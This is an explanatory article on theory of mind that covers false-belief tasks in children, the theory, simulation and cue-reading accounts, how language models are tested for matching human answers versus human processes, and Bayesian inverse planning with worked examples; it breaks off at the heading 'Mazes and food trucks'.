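# Theory-of-mind alignment: what it means for AI to infer mental states as people do, and how to measure it

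## How people infer mental states and how the ability is tested

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and other mental states to others and to use them to explain and predict behaviour. Someone who watches a neighbour stop at the gate, pat her pockets and turn back will probably conclude that she wants her keys and believes she left them indoors, though neither the desire nor the belief is visible. A mental-state inference is this step from what a person does or says to what that person believes, wants or intends. People make such inferences all day, mostly without noticing. Philosophers and psychologists also use "mindreading" and "folk psychology" for much the same capacity.

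Artificial intelligence (AI) language systems now often draw the same conclusions from short stories as people do. Theory-of-mind alignment concerns whether a machine's inferences about minds match human ones only in the answers or also in how they are reached. Researchers study this with tests first developed for children, based on an idea that came from research with a chimpanzee.

### A question about chimpanzees

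The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. They called the ability to infer mental states a theory because nobody can observe those states directly, and because a system of inferences about them can be used to predict what others will do. They did not mean that the theory was explicit, or even good. Premack later restated the question as whether the ape, like humans, attributes states of mind to others and uses them to predict and explain their behaviour (quoted in *Theory of mind in non-verbal apes*, 2001).

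Earlier researchers had given chimpanzees problems to solve themselves, but Premack and Woodruff tested whether a chimpanzee could choose the solution to a person's problem. Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee with long experience of laboratory tests, watched four short videotapes of a human actor in a cage struggling to reach bananas that, for example, hung overhead or lay outside the bars behind a box. The trainer paused each tape near its end, handed Sarah two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room while she chose. She was right on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors came on the problem in which the actor had to unload cement blocks from the box before moving it. In a later set of problems, she matched a key to an actor in a locked cage and a burning paper wick to an actor shivering beside a heater that was not working.

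Premack and Woodruff took this to mean that Sarah understood what the actor was trying to do. They also considered other explanations. Sarah had climbed on and reached for things herself, so she might only have been completing a familiar sequence. They could not rule this out, and they thought association and theory could both play a part, with familiar situations calling up associations and novel ones requiring a theory. Another possibility, which they called "empathy", was that Sarah put herself in the actor's place and picked what she would do there. To test this, they filmed a second actor, a man she seemed not to like. She chose good outcomes for her favourite trainer on all eight trials, but for the other man on only two of eight, often choosing photographs of his mishaps instead. If she had been picking what she would do herself, the actor's identity should have made no difference.

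None of this showed that Sarah attributed beliefs. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) recounts the objection that the philosopher Daniel Dennett and other commentators raised. An observer who knows that there is chocolate in a basket and sees somebody searching for food may expect the searcher to look there simply because that is where the chocolate is, without considering what the searcher believes. Beliefs and facts lead to different predictions only when a belief is false, so a convincing test needs a character who is wrong about something.

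Primatologists at first answered "no" to the 1978 question and put it aside, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, but the question led child psychologists to ask when children acquire a theory of mind.

### Two false-belief tasks

In a false-belief task, the right answer depends on a character's mistaken belief rather than on the facts. Wimmer and Perner (1983) devised one for children aged three to nine, who watched a character put an object in one place and then saw it moved to another while the character was away. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified the design in 1985 to use it with autistic children. Their version, the Sally-Anne task, became the standard one.

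In the Sally-Anne test, a child follows a story in which Sally puts a chocolate in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the chocolate to a box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move and still believes the chocolate is there, although the child knows it is in the box. The experimenter also asks control questions, such as where the chocolate really is, to check that the child has followed the story.

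Psychologists call this design unexpected transfer. A related design, unexpected contents, uses a misleading container instead of a missed event. In the usual children's version, the experimenter shows the child a tube of Smarties, a brand of sweets, and asks what is in it. The child says sweets. The experimenter then opens the tube to reveal pencils, and asks what the child had thought was in it, or what another person who has not looked inside will think. The right answer to both questions is sweets, so the task can test whether children attribute false beliefs to others and to their own earlier selves.

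A written version uses a mislabelled bag. The reader learns that the bag is opaque, full of popcorn and labelled "chocolate". A character who has never seen inside picks it up and reads the label. When asked what she believes is in the bag, the reader has to answer "chocolate" despite knowing that it contains popcorn.

A right answer counted as evidence of belief attribution because a child who answered from her own knowledge of the facts would say "box" or "pencils". Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) write in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that researchers went on to equate passing the Sally-Anne task with being able to attribute false beliefs, and that ability with having a theory of mind. They warn that these equations may not hold. With two containers to choose from, a child who guesses is right half the time, and a child who follows a rule such as "people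 look where they left things" will answer "basket" without any notion of belief. An experimenter can deal with guessing by running more trials, and with the rule by changing the story. If Sally watches through a window while Anne moves the chocolate, she will believe it is in the box, but a child following the rule will still answer "basket".

Wrong answers are harder to interpret. Four-year-olds tend to pass and three-year-olds tend to fail, typically by naming the object's real location. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* compares the mistake to expecting Romeo to stay alive because Juliet is not really dead. Three-year-olds may not yet grasp that a belief can be false. In *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief*, Perner, Leekam and Wimmer (1987) argued for this conceptual limitation over three other explanations: that the children forget essential facts, do not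 know the normal expectations that give rise to the false belief, or misunderstand the question.

Bloom and German were not persuaded, because the child also has to follow two characters, remember two locations and realise that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she *should* look. These are auxiliary demands, meaning things a test requires besides the ability it is supposed to measure. When experimenters simplify the question or provide a memory aid, many three-year-olds pass, although such changes lower the passing age by only about six months to a year. A task with no false belief in it provides stronger evidence. The experimenter photographs a scene, rearranges it and asks what the photograph shows. Three-year-olds fail this too, so their trouble with Sally may have little to do with beliefs as such. Older autistic children, however, pass the photograph task and fail the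 false-belief task, which does point to a specific difficulty with belief.

Younger children also show some grasp of other minds outside the standard test. In an experiment by Daniela O'Neill, cited by Bloom and German, two-year-olds watched someone put a toy on a high shelf and later asked a parent to help them get it. They were more likely to name the toy and gesture to its location if the parent had been out of the room when it was put there. Bloom and German conclude that failing the standard test may not be informative about a child or an animal, although passing it is.

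Researchers disagree about the age at which children first track false beliefs. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon measured how long 15-month-old infants looked at a scene, instead of asking a verbal question. The infants looked longer when an actor reached for a toy in a place that did not fit her belief, whether that belief was true or false. Onishi and Baillargeon concluded that infants of that age already represent false beliefs. Researchers have since had enough trouble replicating such findings that Rakoczy, in *The Development of Implicit Theory of Mind*, writes of a replication crisis.

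### Three accounts of how people do it

The tasks measure whether people attribute the right mental state. There are three main proposals for how they do it, which is a separate question.

The theory account takes Premack and Woodruff's word "theory" more or less literally. On this account, people have a body of principles, mostly tacit, about what causes mental states and what mental states cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997, revised 2017) gives two examples. Someone who looks towards an object in good conditions will see it. Someone who wants an outcome, and believes that a certain action will bring it about, will normally decide to take that action. These two principles are nearly enough to solve the Sally-Anne task. Sally saw the chocolate go into the basket, so she believed it was there. She did not see Anne move it, so she still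 believes it is there. She wants the chocolate, so she will go to the basket. Here the observer predicts an action from mental states. To infer mental states from an action, the observer reasons backwards and asks which beliefs and desires would have produced it. Researchers now have a mathematical version of this step. Supporters of the theory account disagree about where the principles come from. Some think that children work them out much as scientists do, by revising hypotheses against evidence, and others think that the core is innate.

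If this is right, people should be about as good at understanding others as their theory is. If the theory lacks a principle, they should make the same error wherever they need that principle, including when they judge themselves. This fits the finding that young children fail to report their own earlier belief about the Smarties tube.

The simulation account does without most of the principles. A chess player can predict her opponent's next move by imagining herself on the other side of the board, with the opponent's aims and beliefs, and deciding what she would do. She then attributes that decision to the opponent. She doesn't need a theory of how people decide because she can use her own decision-making. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compare using a theory to calculating how an aeroplane will behave from aerodynamics, and simulation to building a model of the aeroplane and testing it,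 with the observer's own mind serving as the model.

The characteristic prediction of simulation theory is that people will make egocentric errors. Someone simulating another person's mind has to set aside her own knowledge and preferences, which takes effort, so her attributions should lean towards what she herself knows and wants. People do tend to assume that others know what they know, a bias psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Some clinical evidence also supports simulation. People with Huntington's disease, which damages the brain, have difficulty both feeling disgust and recognising it on another person's face. They can still recognise disgust from visual evidence other than faces, so the philosopher Luca Barlassina explains their case by a mixture of simulation and theory.

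It is difficult to find an observation that cleanly separates the two accounts. A three-year-old who says that Sally will look in the box may lack a principle about false belief, or may have failed to set aside her own knowledge of where the chocolate is, and either failure would produce the same wrong answer. Premack and Woodruff's test with the disliked actor is also less decisive than it looks, since a good simulator adjusts for who the other person is. They conceded in a footnote that this more flexible kind of empathy might be indistinguishable from a theory of mind. Dennett noted that if he pretends to be a suspension bridge in a high wind, what he imagines depends on what he knows of physics, and he asked why pretending to be another person should be any different. Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman replied that two human minds, unlike a person and a bridge, are similar enough that one can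 run the same process as the other without a description of it. That seems right for ordinary reasoning, but, as Heal accepts, predicting how a drug will affect somebody's mood requires information about the drug.

On the cue-reading account, people go straight from visible features to mental states. For example, they seem to see that a wince is painful without having to work it out. Gallagher (2008), in *Direct perception in the intersubjective context*, argues against both the theory and simulation accounts that people often perceive the intentions and feelings of others directly. Vision scientists have a related but narrower idea, that the visual system detects agents and goals from patterns of motion. Adults who watch a film of moving geometric shapes readily describe small shapes as fleeing from a large triangle, though they know the shapes have no desires. If such impressions are perceptual,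 they should be fast and hard to suppress, and small changes in the motion should alter them regardless of what the viewer knows.

False beliefs are hard to infer from visible cues. When Sally comes back into the room, her face and walk don't show where she thinks the chocolate is, so an observer has to rely on what happened earlier and what she missed. Gallagher claims that direct perception has an important role, which leaves room for other processes. In *The Cognitive Architecture of Perceived Animacy*, Gao, Baker and colleagues combine perception and inference in a single model. A search across the whole scene picks out movements that look goal-directed, and a slower, selective process then infers the intention behind them.

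Many philosophers and psychologists now favour mixtures of theory and simulation, but they disagree about the proportions. As a result, there is no agreed description of the human process to compare a machine's process with.

### From a children's story to a text prompt

The machines are mostly language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict text and usually train further to follow instructions. A language model assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word that could come next in a passage. The system selects one, adds it to the passage, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. To give a language model the Sally-Anne task, a researcher writes a prompt that tells the story in a few sentences and ends with a question or an unfinished sentence, such as "Sally will look for the chocolate in the". The researcher then reads the continuation or compares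 the probabilities of "basket" and "box".

Converting the test to text changes what it requires. A child watching the dolls has to notice for herself that Sally was absent when the chocolate was moved, whereas a reader is told this in the text. The reader also has no faces or movements to interpret, and some of the words hint at the answer. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, divide the use of theory of mind into two steps: deciding whether, and how deeply, to think about somebody's mental states, and then working out what those states are. They argue that a written vignette largely gives away the first step. For example, the question "Where does Sally think the chocolate is?" shows the reader that her beliefs matter. They tested this by asking models how many layers of belief about belief each question involved in two sets of false-belief questions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI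 model released in 2024, was almost always right.

If a model reads about Sally and continues the story with "basket", it gives the same answer a four-year-old would. The child may have reasoned from what Sally saw to what she believes, or may have imagined being Sally. In this story, a rule that people look for things where they left them would also produce "basket". The shared answer therefore doesn't show whether the model and the child reached it in the same way.

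## Matching human answers and matching human processes

Hu and colleagues use simple notation to distinguish matching answers from matching processes. A person sees someone's actions, A, and attributes mental states, M, through some process f, so M = f(A). A language model that reads a description of the same actions produces an attribution, M′, by its own process, f′. Answer match means that the attributions agree (M = M′), and process match means that the computations are similar (f = f′). In the Sally-Anne story, M and M′ can agree even if f is reasoning about belief and f′ is only a rule about where people left things.

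Researchers who write that a model "has" a theory of mind may mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that the model gives the same answers as people. A stronger claim is that it also computes those answers the same way. The strongest claim is that this shared process is also theory-like, meaning that it reasons backwards from actions as the theory account describes. Hu and colleagues describe the claims as nested, since each includes the weaker ones. The strongest claim also depends on the unsettled dispute between the theory, simulation and cue-reading accounts. If people mostly simulate, a machine could match the human process perfectly without being theory-like.

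The nesting holds only if the same process starts from the same information. Otherwise, it can lead to different answers. Two people may reason in the same way about a colleague who picked up the red folder instead of the green one and still disagree about what he wanted, because only one of them knows that he is colour-blind.

Hu and colleagues think much of the dispute about language models comes from this ambiguity. Reports of success mostly compare a model's answers with people's, while reports of failure mostly rest on altered stories that researchers write to test whether the model gets its answers in a human-like way. Both kinds of report can be true of the same model.

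Hu and colleagues' simplest illustration is multiplication. Someone who works out 34 × 27 on paper multiplies 34 by 20 and by 7, then adds 680 and 238 to get 918. A machine could instead look up 918 in a stored table of the products of all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers. Either works if only the product matters, but the machine with the table has not learned the human method. Hu and colleagues concede that people sometimes use tables too. Most adults remember that 7 × 8 is 56 rather than calculating it. People may also mix calculation and memory when they infer mental states. A psychologist who has run the Sally-Anne task for years, for example, probably answers "basket" from memory.

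Their other example is the mirror test. An experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and shows it a mirror. If it touches its own forehead and not the reflection, the experimenter concludes that it recognises itself. Now suppose that an engineer hears about the test and programs a robot to touch its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view. The robot would pass, but it would presumably also touch its forehead in front of a red traffic light. Its passing doesn't show that it recognises itself, or that the test is no good for children.

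### Accuracy and non-human theories

A machine can match human answers and still be wrong about what someone believes, because people misjudge each other's beliefs. Matching and being right are easy to confuse in a false-belief story, where the author decides what Sally saw and adults agree about what follows, so the human answer is also the correct one. A teacher who has just heard that an exam has moved may wrongly assume that her pupils know too, an error called the curse of knowledge. A machine that made the same assumption would match the teacher's answer but be wrong about the pupils.

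Some researchers care mainly about accuracy. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, treats the problem as learning to understand the agents a machine actually meets, so that it can predict and explain their behavior. Cuzzolin borrows from human psychology but does not use resemblance to a human observer as the criterion. One proposed principle is that a machine with no evidence about a person should begin by simulating that person with its own thinking process. This is a sensible default for people, whose minds are alike, but it could give a machine poor first guesses if its process is unlike ours. Language models have already made an error of roughly this kind. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, report that models asked to predict people's choices between gambles predicted far more rational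 choices than people actually make.

A machine might also have a theory of mind that differs from the human one. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model has a causal account of how mental states produce behaviour, whether or not people share it. Such an account should be coherent, combining beliefs, desires and costs systematically, and abstract, applying across domains such as films and fruit. It should also be consistent, so that the desires the model infers from an action would, under the same account, have led to that action. GPT-4o fell short on their tests.

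A system with a foreign theory of mind might assume that everybody has a perfect memory. It would predict that a man who left his car in a large car park a month ago will walk straight to it. If it observed him wandering between the rows, it would infer that he was not looking for his car. Both conclusions are wrong, but they follow from the same assumption, which the system uses both to predict behaviour and to infer mental states from it. The overview *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports the related view that a language model takes in and processes the world differently from people, so we should expect it to express theory of mind differently.

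Some imagined systems show how these four targets can come apart:

| System and situation | Gives people's answers | Uses people's process | Right about the person | Has a coherent theory of minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rule that people look where they left things, in the standard Sally-Anne story | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A copy of human reasoning, including the curse of knowledge, judging pupils who have not heard about the exam | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if people have one |
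| A copy of human reasoning that lacks the fact that glass is see-through, in a story about a glass chest | No | Yes | No | Yes, if people have one |
| A statistical program that detects from past records which customers have misread a bill, when human staff cannot tell | No | No | Yes | No |
| The assumption that everybody has a perfect memory, applied to the man in the car park | No | No | No | Yes |

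Which target is worth pursuing depends on what the system is for.

### How alike two processes have to be

Taken literally, f = f′ is too strict a standard, since no two human brains do anything in exactly the same way. A claim that two processes match must therefore specify the level of detail of the comparison. The usual levels come from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three in 1982. The computational level is the problem a system solves and its ideal solution. The algorithmic level is the representations and steps the system uses to reach or approximate that solution. The implementation level is the physical parts that carry out those steps. One of Marr's examples was a cash register, which solves the problem of addition. A shopkeeper with a pencil solves the same problem but works in decimal digits and carries the tens, while an electronic cash register works in binary,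 so the two match only at the computational level.

Two different algorithms can also solve the problem of tracking false beliefs. One keeps a separate map of the world for each character and updates it only when that character is present. The other keeps a single list of events and notes who witnessed each. To work out where Sally thinks the chocolate is, it searches the list for the last move of the chocolate that she saw. Both algorithms give the same answer to every story about who saw what, and either could run in neurons or on a computer chip.

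The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished between weak and strong equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also run the same algorithm using the same basic operations. Varma (2014), in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*, treats Pylyshyn's scheme as a parallel to Marr's. Pylyshyn's is stricter about the middle level because it also compares functional architecture, the set of operations that a system can perform in a single step. A chip may add two numbers in one step while a person needs several, so systems with identical flowcharts can work quite differently. To find the basic operations of the human mind, Pylyshyn proposed looking for functions that a person's goals, beliefs and knowledge cannot influence. Strongly equivalent systems can be made of different physical materials,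 just as one program can run on different machines.

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, could match people at the computational level only. Much of the text it learns to predict describes what people think and do, so training favours networks that get characters' beliefs right, however they do it. A transformer can also use every earlier word in its input at once, and it passes each token, a word or piece of a word, through a fixed number of layers. A human reader takes in events one after another and can hold only a little in memory. People might therefore do better to keep track of what Sally believes as they read, while a transformer could easily go back to the sentence in which she left the room. Nobody expects a match at the implementation level, since transformers run on chips and brains are made of living cells. Most researchers use "process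 match" to mean a match at the level of the algorithm.

Even when a model and a person are given "the same problem", they are only approximately solving the same one, because being trained to predict text still affects the model's answers. Researchers asked GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29. Ku and colleagues attribute this to 30 being more common in text, which is irrelevant to counting. When GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher, it got 51% of messages right if the hidden message was a probable sentence and 13% if it was an improbable string of words. A model might similarly agree with people about ordinary stories but disagree with them when the right answer is unlikely to appear in text.

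On the other hand, GPT-4 made some of the same errors as people. Its probability estimates for related events did not add up as probability theory requires, and they deviated in the same pattern as people's. Language models, like people, are also more likely to accept an argument as valid when its conclusion is believable. Shared mistakes are better evidence of a shared process than shared right answers, because fewer methods lead to the same wrong answer than to the right one. But the training text contains many human mistakes, and a network could reproduce them by predicting that text well.

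There may also be no single correct list of a network's steps. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) see no reason to expect a unique division of a neural network into parts. They point out that biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real mechanism. If they are right, a researcher who reports a process match should say under which description of the two processes the match holds. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to compare patterns of activity spread across a network with a psychologist's symbolic description of the mind, and do not try to resolve the problem.

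### What answers can settle

Some argue that answers alone can never show how a system reached them. Suppose a test-writer has 100 different two-choice stories and gives a model 40 of them. The model could answer the other 60 in 2⁶⁰ ways, more than a billion billion, and each is a different function that fits everything the test-writer has observed. Testing more stories reduces that number, but there is no end to the stories one could write. Even knowing all the answers would determine only the function and not which algorithm the model uses to compute it, as the two ways of tracking Sally's beliefs show.

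Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes an extreme case of matching human answers without matching human processes. The philosopher imagined a machine whose programmers have written down every sensible typed conversation of a certain length. When a judge types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It can chat about politics or about where Sally will look for her chocolate, but it only looks up replies, and the programmers did all the thinking. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing behind it, since two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, yet process information differently.

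Nobody could build such a machine. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ strings of 100 words. Most are nonsense, but the sensible ones would vastly outnumber the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. This leaves Block's argument intact, because it is about what "intelligent" means and needs only a conceivable machine. But a complete table would not fit inside a real language model, so a model that answers questions about a wide range of unfamiliar stories must be using something more compact. That could be belief reasoning or a large collection of shortcuts, meaning regularities in the stories that give right answers without such reasoning.

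Unfamiliar cases help to distinguish matching answers from matching processes. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, imagines a machine that gets 100 easy products right and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Averaging the results into a score of 99% for multiplication would be silly, because the one failure suggests that the machine never had a general method. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, found a real case. LLaMA2, a language model from Meta, beat people at recognising faux pas, in which a speaker says something hurtful without realising it. The correct answer was always that the speaker didn't know. When the researchers wrote stories in which the speaker probably did know, the advantage proved illusory. LLaMA2 may simply have tended to assume that speakers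 didn't know.

However, a new case stops being new once a model has been trained on it. Hu and colleagues warn of "training away", in which a developer updates a model on the items it failed. They compare this to adding each missed product to a multiplication table, which raises the score without changing the method. They recommend testing openly available models, which do not change between tests.

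The time an answer takes can also be evidence of how it was produced. Dawson's *What Is Cognitive Psychology* (2022) discusses three kinds of evidence for strong equivalence: relative complexity, errors and intermediate states. Long multiplication takes more steps as the numbers get longer, but looking up the product in a table may not. In the false-belief case, a reader who keeps a map for every character should slow down as characters join the story and then answer quickly. A reader who searches a list of events should read at a steady pace and take longer to answer.

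*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that evidence of this sort cannot decide between computational models of human thought unless the states the models posit correspond to kinds of brain state. The worry is fair, because a slow search becomes a fast one on hardware that can examine the whole list at once, so timing depends on the architecture as much as on the algorithm. Concluding that timing is irrelevant seems too strong, but anyone who relies on it has to assume something about what the hardware can do in one step.

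With a language model, researchers can also intervene, by switching off part of the network or replacing its internal state, and see whether the answer changes. If a model has a separate record of Sally's belief, altering that record should change its answer about where she will look but not its answer about where the chocolate is. Comparable experiments on a human brain are mostly impossible, so researchers can examine f′ far more directly than f. Williams and colleagues object to treating such work as a rival to studying behaviour. Edge cases and patterns of breakdown suggest which mechanisms to look for, and researchers usually judge an intervention by its effect on what the model does.

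Answers can make some processes much less likely than others, but they do not prove which process produced them. The same is true of people. Two children who multiply correctly may be using different methods, and a teacher can often tell whether they are from the mistakes they make on other problems.

### Whether behaviour is enough

Some philosophers and computer scientists would say that the search for a matching process is irrelevant. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine passes as intelligent if a judge who exchanges typed messages with it and with a person cannot tell which is which. edX's *24.09x Minds and Machines*, a philosophy course, presents this as a behaviourist definition of intelligence, one that looks only at what a system does. A behaviourist about theory of mind holds that a system has the ability if it reliably works out what people believe in any situation we try,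 because there is nothing more to having it. Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, recalls Turing's remark that people follow a "polite convention" that everyone thinks, rather than arguing over whether their acquaintances do.

A more modest version of the view puts the burden of proof on the doubters. *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2025) argues that calling language models "just next-token predictors" does not by itself justify denying them cognition. That seems right, because the training objective specifies which outputs score well but not how the network produces them. *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues, 2025) describes success on the tests as behavioural mimicry and favours studying how people and AI systems work together instead.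 But "mimicry" is also a claim about process, and high scores do not establish whether a model is mimicking or reasoning.

The usual reply to the behaviourist is that a reliable system must also give the right answers in situations nobody has tried, and the best guide to those is often the process. For example, a table of two-digit products cannot be used to look up the product of three-digit numbers. The polite convention that other people think also rests on more than conversation. People know that their acquaintances have brains and childhoods like their own, which is evidence about how they think. Ullman gives the example of a voice that wishes a passer-by a nice day. Ignoring it is rude if it comes from a person, but not if it comes from a recording triggered by a motion detector.

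This reply does not refute a behaviourist who counts behaviour in every possible situation. Block's machine matches an intelligent person in all of them, at least within the length of its conversations, and whether to call it intelligent is partly a decision about how to use the word. Whether its process matches a person's does not depend on that decision. If "theory of mind" refers only to behaviour, the machine has one, but f ≠ f′ is still true.

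Kosinski offers an opposing thought experiment in which each neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain is replaced with a device that does exactly what the neuron did. The result should still count as understanding Chinese and having a theory of mind, even though no single device understands anything. This is persuasive, but it does not support judging by answers alone. The replica keeps the brain's whole organisation and changes only the material, so it matches the speaker at Marr's algorithmic level. Kosinski then imagines a series of networks, from a single device through a trained language model to the full replica, and asks at which stage theory of mind appears, but leaves the answer to the reader.

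### Kosinski's dilemma

The first version of Kosinski's paper, published in February 2023, had a title suggesting that theory of mind may have emerged spontaneously in language models. Kosinski argued that either the standard tests are valid and models that pass them have theory of mind, or the models lack it and something is wrong with the tests, in which case psychologists should reconsider decades of work with children. According to Ullman, Kosinski took the first option.

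Ullman rejected the premise that the models passed. GPT-3.5, the best model in Kosinski's first study, could follow the story in which Mark moves John's cat from a basket to a box while John is out. But when both men came back and the prompt asked where Mark thought the cat was, the model gave a 99% probability to the basket, even though Mark had put the cat in the box himself. Kosinski answered that a handful of failures does not show how often a model succeeds, and made the tests harder. In the November 2024 version, each false-belief story comes with three others in which the character's belief is true, and all four also appear in reverse, so a model that always assumes the character is mistaken would fail. GPT-4 still solved three quarters of the tasks, about as many as a six-year-old.

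One can also reject both options. Ullman expected later models to pass the altered stories too, and argued that one could still trust the tests for children while doubting what they show about machines. The robot in front of the mirror illustrates the same point. A test is valid for a group if the ability is the most likely explanation of a pass in that group. A four-year-old has met very few Sally-Anne stories and cannot have memorised the literature on them, but a language model may well have read it. A model that passes may still have a theory of mind, but its pass is weaker evidence of one than a child's would be.

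Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter in reply to Kosinski, propose following the example of animal research. Morgan's Canon, a long-standing rule in that field, recommends explaining an animal's behaviour by simpler psychological faculties where possible. Pang and colleagues allow that the rule may lack justification, but they think it is also a mistake to overlook simple association as an explanation. Primatologists have mostly stopped expecting one experiment to settle the question. They rule out alternatives one at a time and build a cumulative case from several kinds of evidence. Pang and colleagues call for the same approach to language models, and leave open that the models may turn out to have a genuine theory of mind.

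One proposed test keeps the form of a false-belief story but makes the container transparent. It is modeled on an experiment in which chimpanzees had to infer from their own experience what a competitor could see. According to Pang and colleagues, a model that still attributes a false belief has probably been explicitly trained on such tasks. GPT-3.5 made this error in Ullman's study, giving a 95% probability to "chocolate" as what a person would believe was in a clear plastic bag of popcorn. But the error could have other causes. A model may not connect "transparent" with being able to see inside, and Hu and colleagues note that people also do worse on altered stories of this kind.

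The letter's more demanding proposal is to use tasks whose whole pattern, not just the names and objects, differs from anything in the published literature. People with a theory of mind wrote the training text and gave the feedback that developers use in later training, so a model might pass any familiar kind of task by recognising the pattern. Researchers who cannot see the training data will find it hard to be sure that a pattern is new. Pang and colleagues also suggest trying to improve an older model's performance without altering its network. They argue that a large gain would indicate that patterns in the material could account for newer models' scores. The gain might equally mean that the older model already had the ability but needed help to use it.

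## Inverse planning as a model of the human process

Judging whether a machine infers mental states as people do requires a description of how people do it. The most developed description is inverse planning, a mathematical version of the backward reasoning in the theory account. It assumes that observers expect other people to act roughly rationally. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compares inferring mental states to vision. Computer graphics calculates the image that a scene would produce, and vision recovers the scene from the image. Working backwards is harder than working forwards in both cases, because many scenes could produce the same image and many states of mind could produce the same action, so the observer needs some prior idea of which are likely.

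Psychologists also call the approach Bayesian theory of mind, because it uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from actions to mental states. It produces numbers that researchers can compare with people's judgements.

### From desires to actions and back

The calculation starts with a forward model, which gives the probability that an agent with belief b and desire d, in situation s, will take action a. It first assigns each action a utility:

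U(a) = R(a) − C(a)

R(a) is the reward, meaning how much the agent would value the outcome that she expects from the action. It depends on her desire and her belief. C(a) is what the action costs her in that situation, in effort or time. A function called softmax then turns utilities into probabilities:

P(a | b, d, s) = exp(β U(a)) / Σ exp(β U(a′))

The bar means "given", and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The sum Σ runs over every action a′ open to the agent, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter β (beta) sets how reliably the agent takes the best action. When β = 0, she chooses at random, and when β is large, she almost always picks the action with the highest utility. Softmax allows for slips and for motives the observer has not thought of.

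Bayes' rule reverses the direction:

P(b, d | a, s) = P(a | b, d, s) × P(b, d | s) / P(a | s)

P(b, d | s) is the prior, the probability the observer assigned to a combination of belief and desire before seeing the action. P(a | s) is the overall probability of the action, averaged over all combinations and weighted by their priors. The left side is the posterior, the probability the observer assigns to the combination after seeing the action.

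To test GPT-4o, Muchovej and colleagues designed a setting simple enough to work through by hand. A character stands next to a closed box, across the room from a covered basket, and can take a fruit from one of them. Suppose she believes that the box holds an orange and the basket an apple. Her preferred fruit gives her a utility of 3 and the other gives her 1. Walking to the basket reduces her utility by 1, opening the box doesn't reduce it, and β is 1. The observer knows what she believes but not which fruit she prefers, and thinks either preference equally likely.

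| | Utility of box | Utility of basket | P(box) | P(basket) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple-lover | 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Orange-lover | 3 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

An apple-lover chooses the basket with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)) = 7.39 / 10.11 = 0.73. If the observer sees her walk to the basket, the even priors cancel and the probability that she is an apple-lover is 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.05) = 0.94. If she takes the box instead, the probability that she is an orange-lover is only 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.27) = 0.78.

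The difference comes from the walk. An orange-lover who crossed the room would get the fruit she likes less, so almost nobody but an apple-lover does it. The box is close at hand, and an apple-lover will settle for it about a quarter of the time. If the basket and the box were equally close, the probability that she preferred the fruit she chose would be 0.88 for either choice. People likewise infer more about a man's taste in bread when he drives across town for a particular loaf than when he buys one from the shop downstairs. The inference also depends on the prior. If only one person in four preferred apples, the probability that someone who walked to the basket is an apple-lover would be 0.84 instead of 0.94.

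The calculation doesn't use the actual contents of the box and basket. If someone has secretly swapped the fruit, an apple-lover will still head for the basket, and the observer will still correctly infer her taste. The observer can use the same equation to infer a belief from a known desire. An observer who knows that she loves apples, but is unsure where she thinks they are, can be 94% confident after seeing her cross the room that she expects an apple in the basket.

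If the observer knows neither her taste nor her belief, the walk suggests only that she expects her favourite fruit in the basket. She is equally likely to be an apple-lover who expects an apple or an orange-lover who expects an orange, with a probability of 0.47 each. Learning either her belief or her taste would settle the other. An account of mental-state inference therefore has to handle beliefs and desires together.

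### Mazes and food trucks

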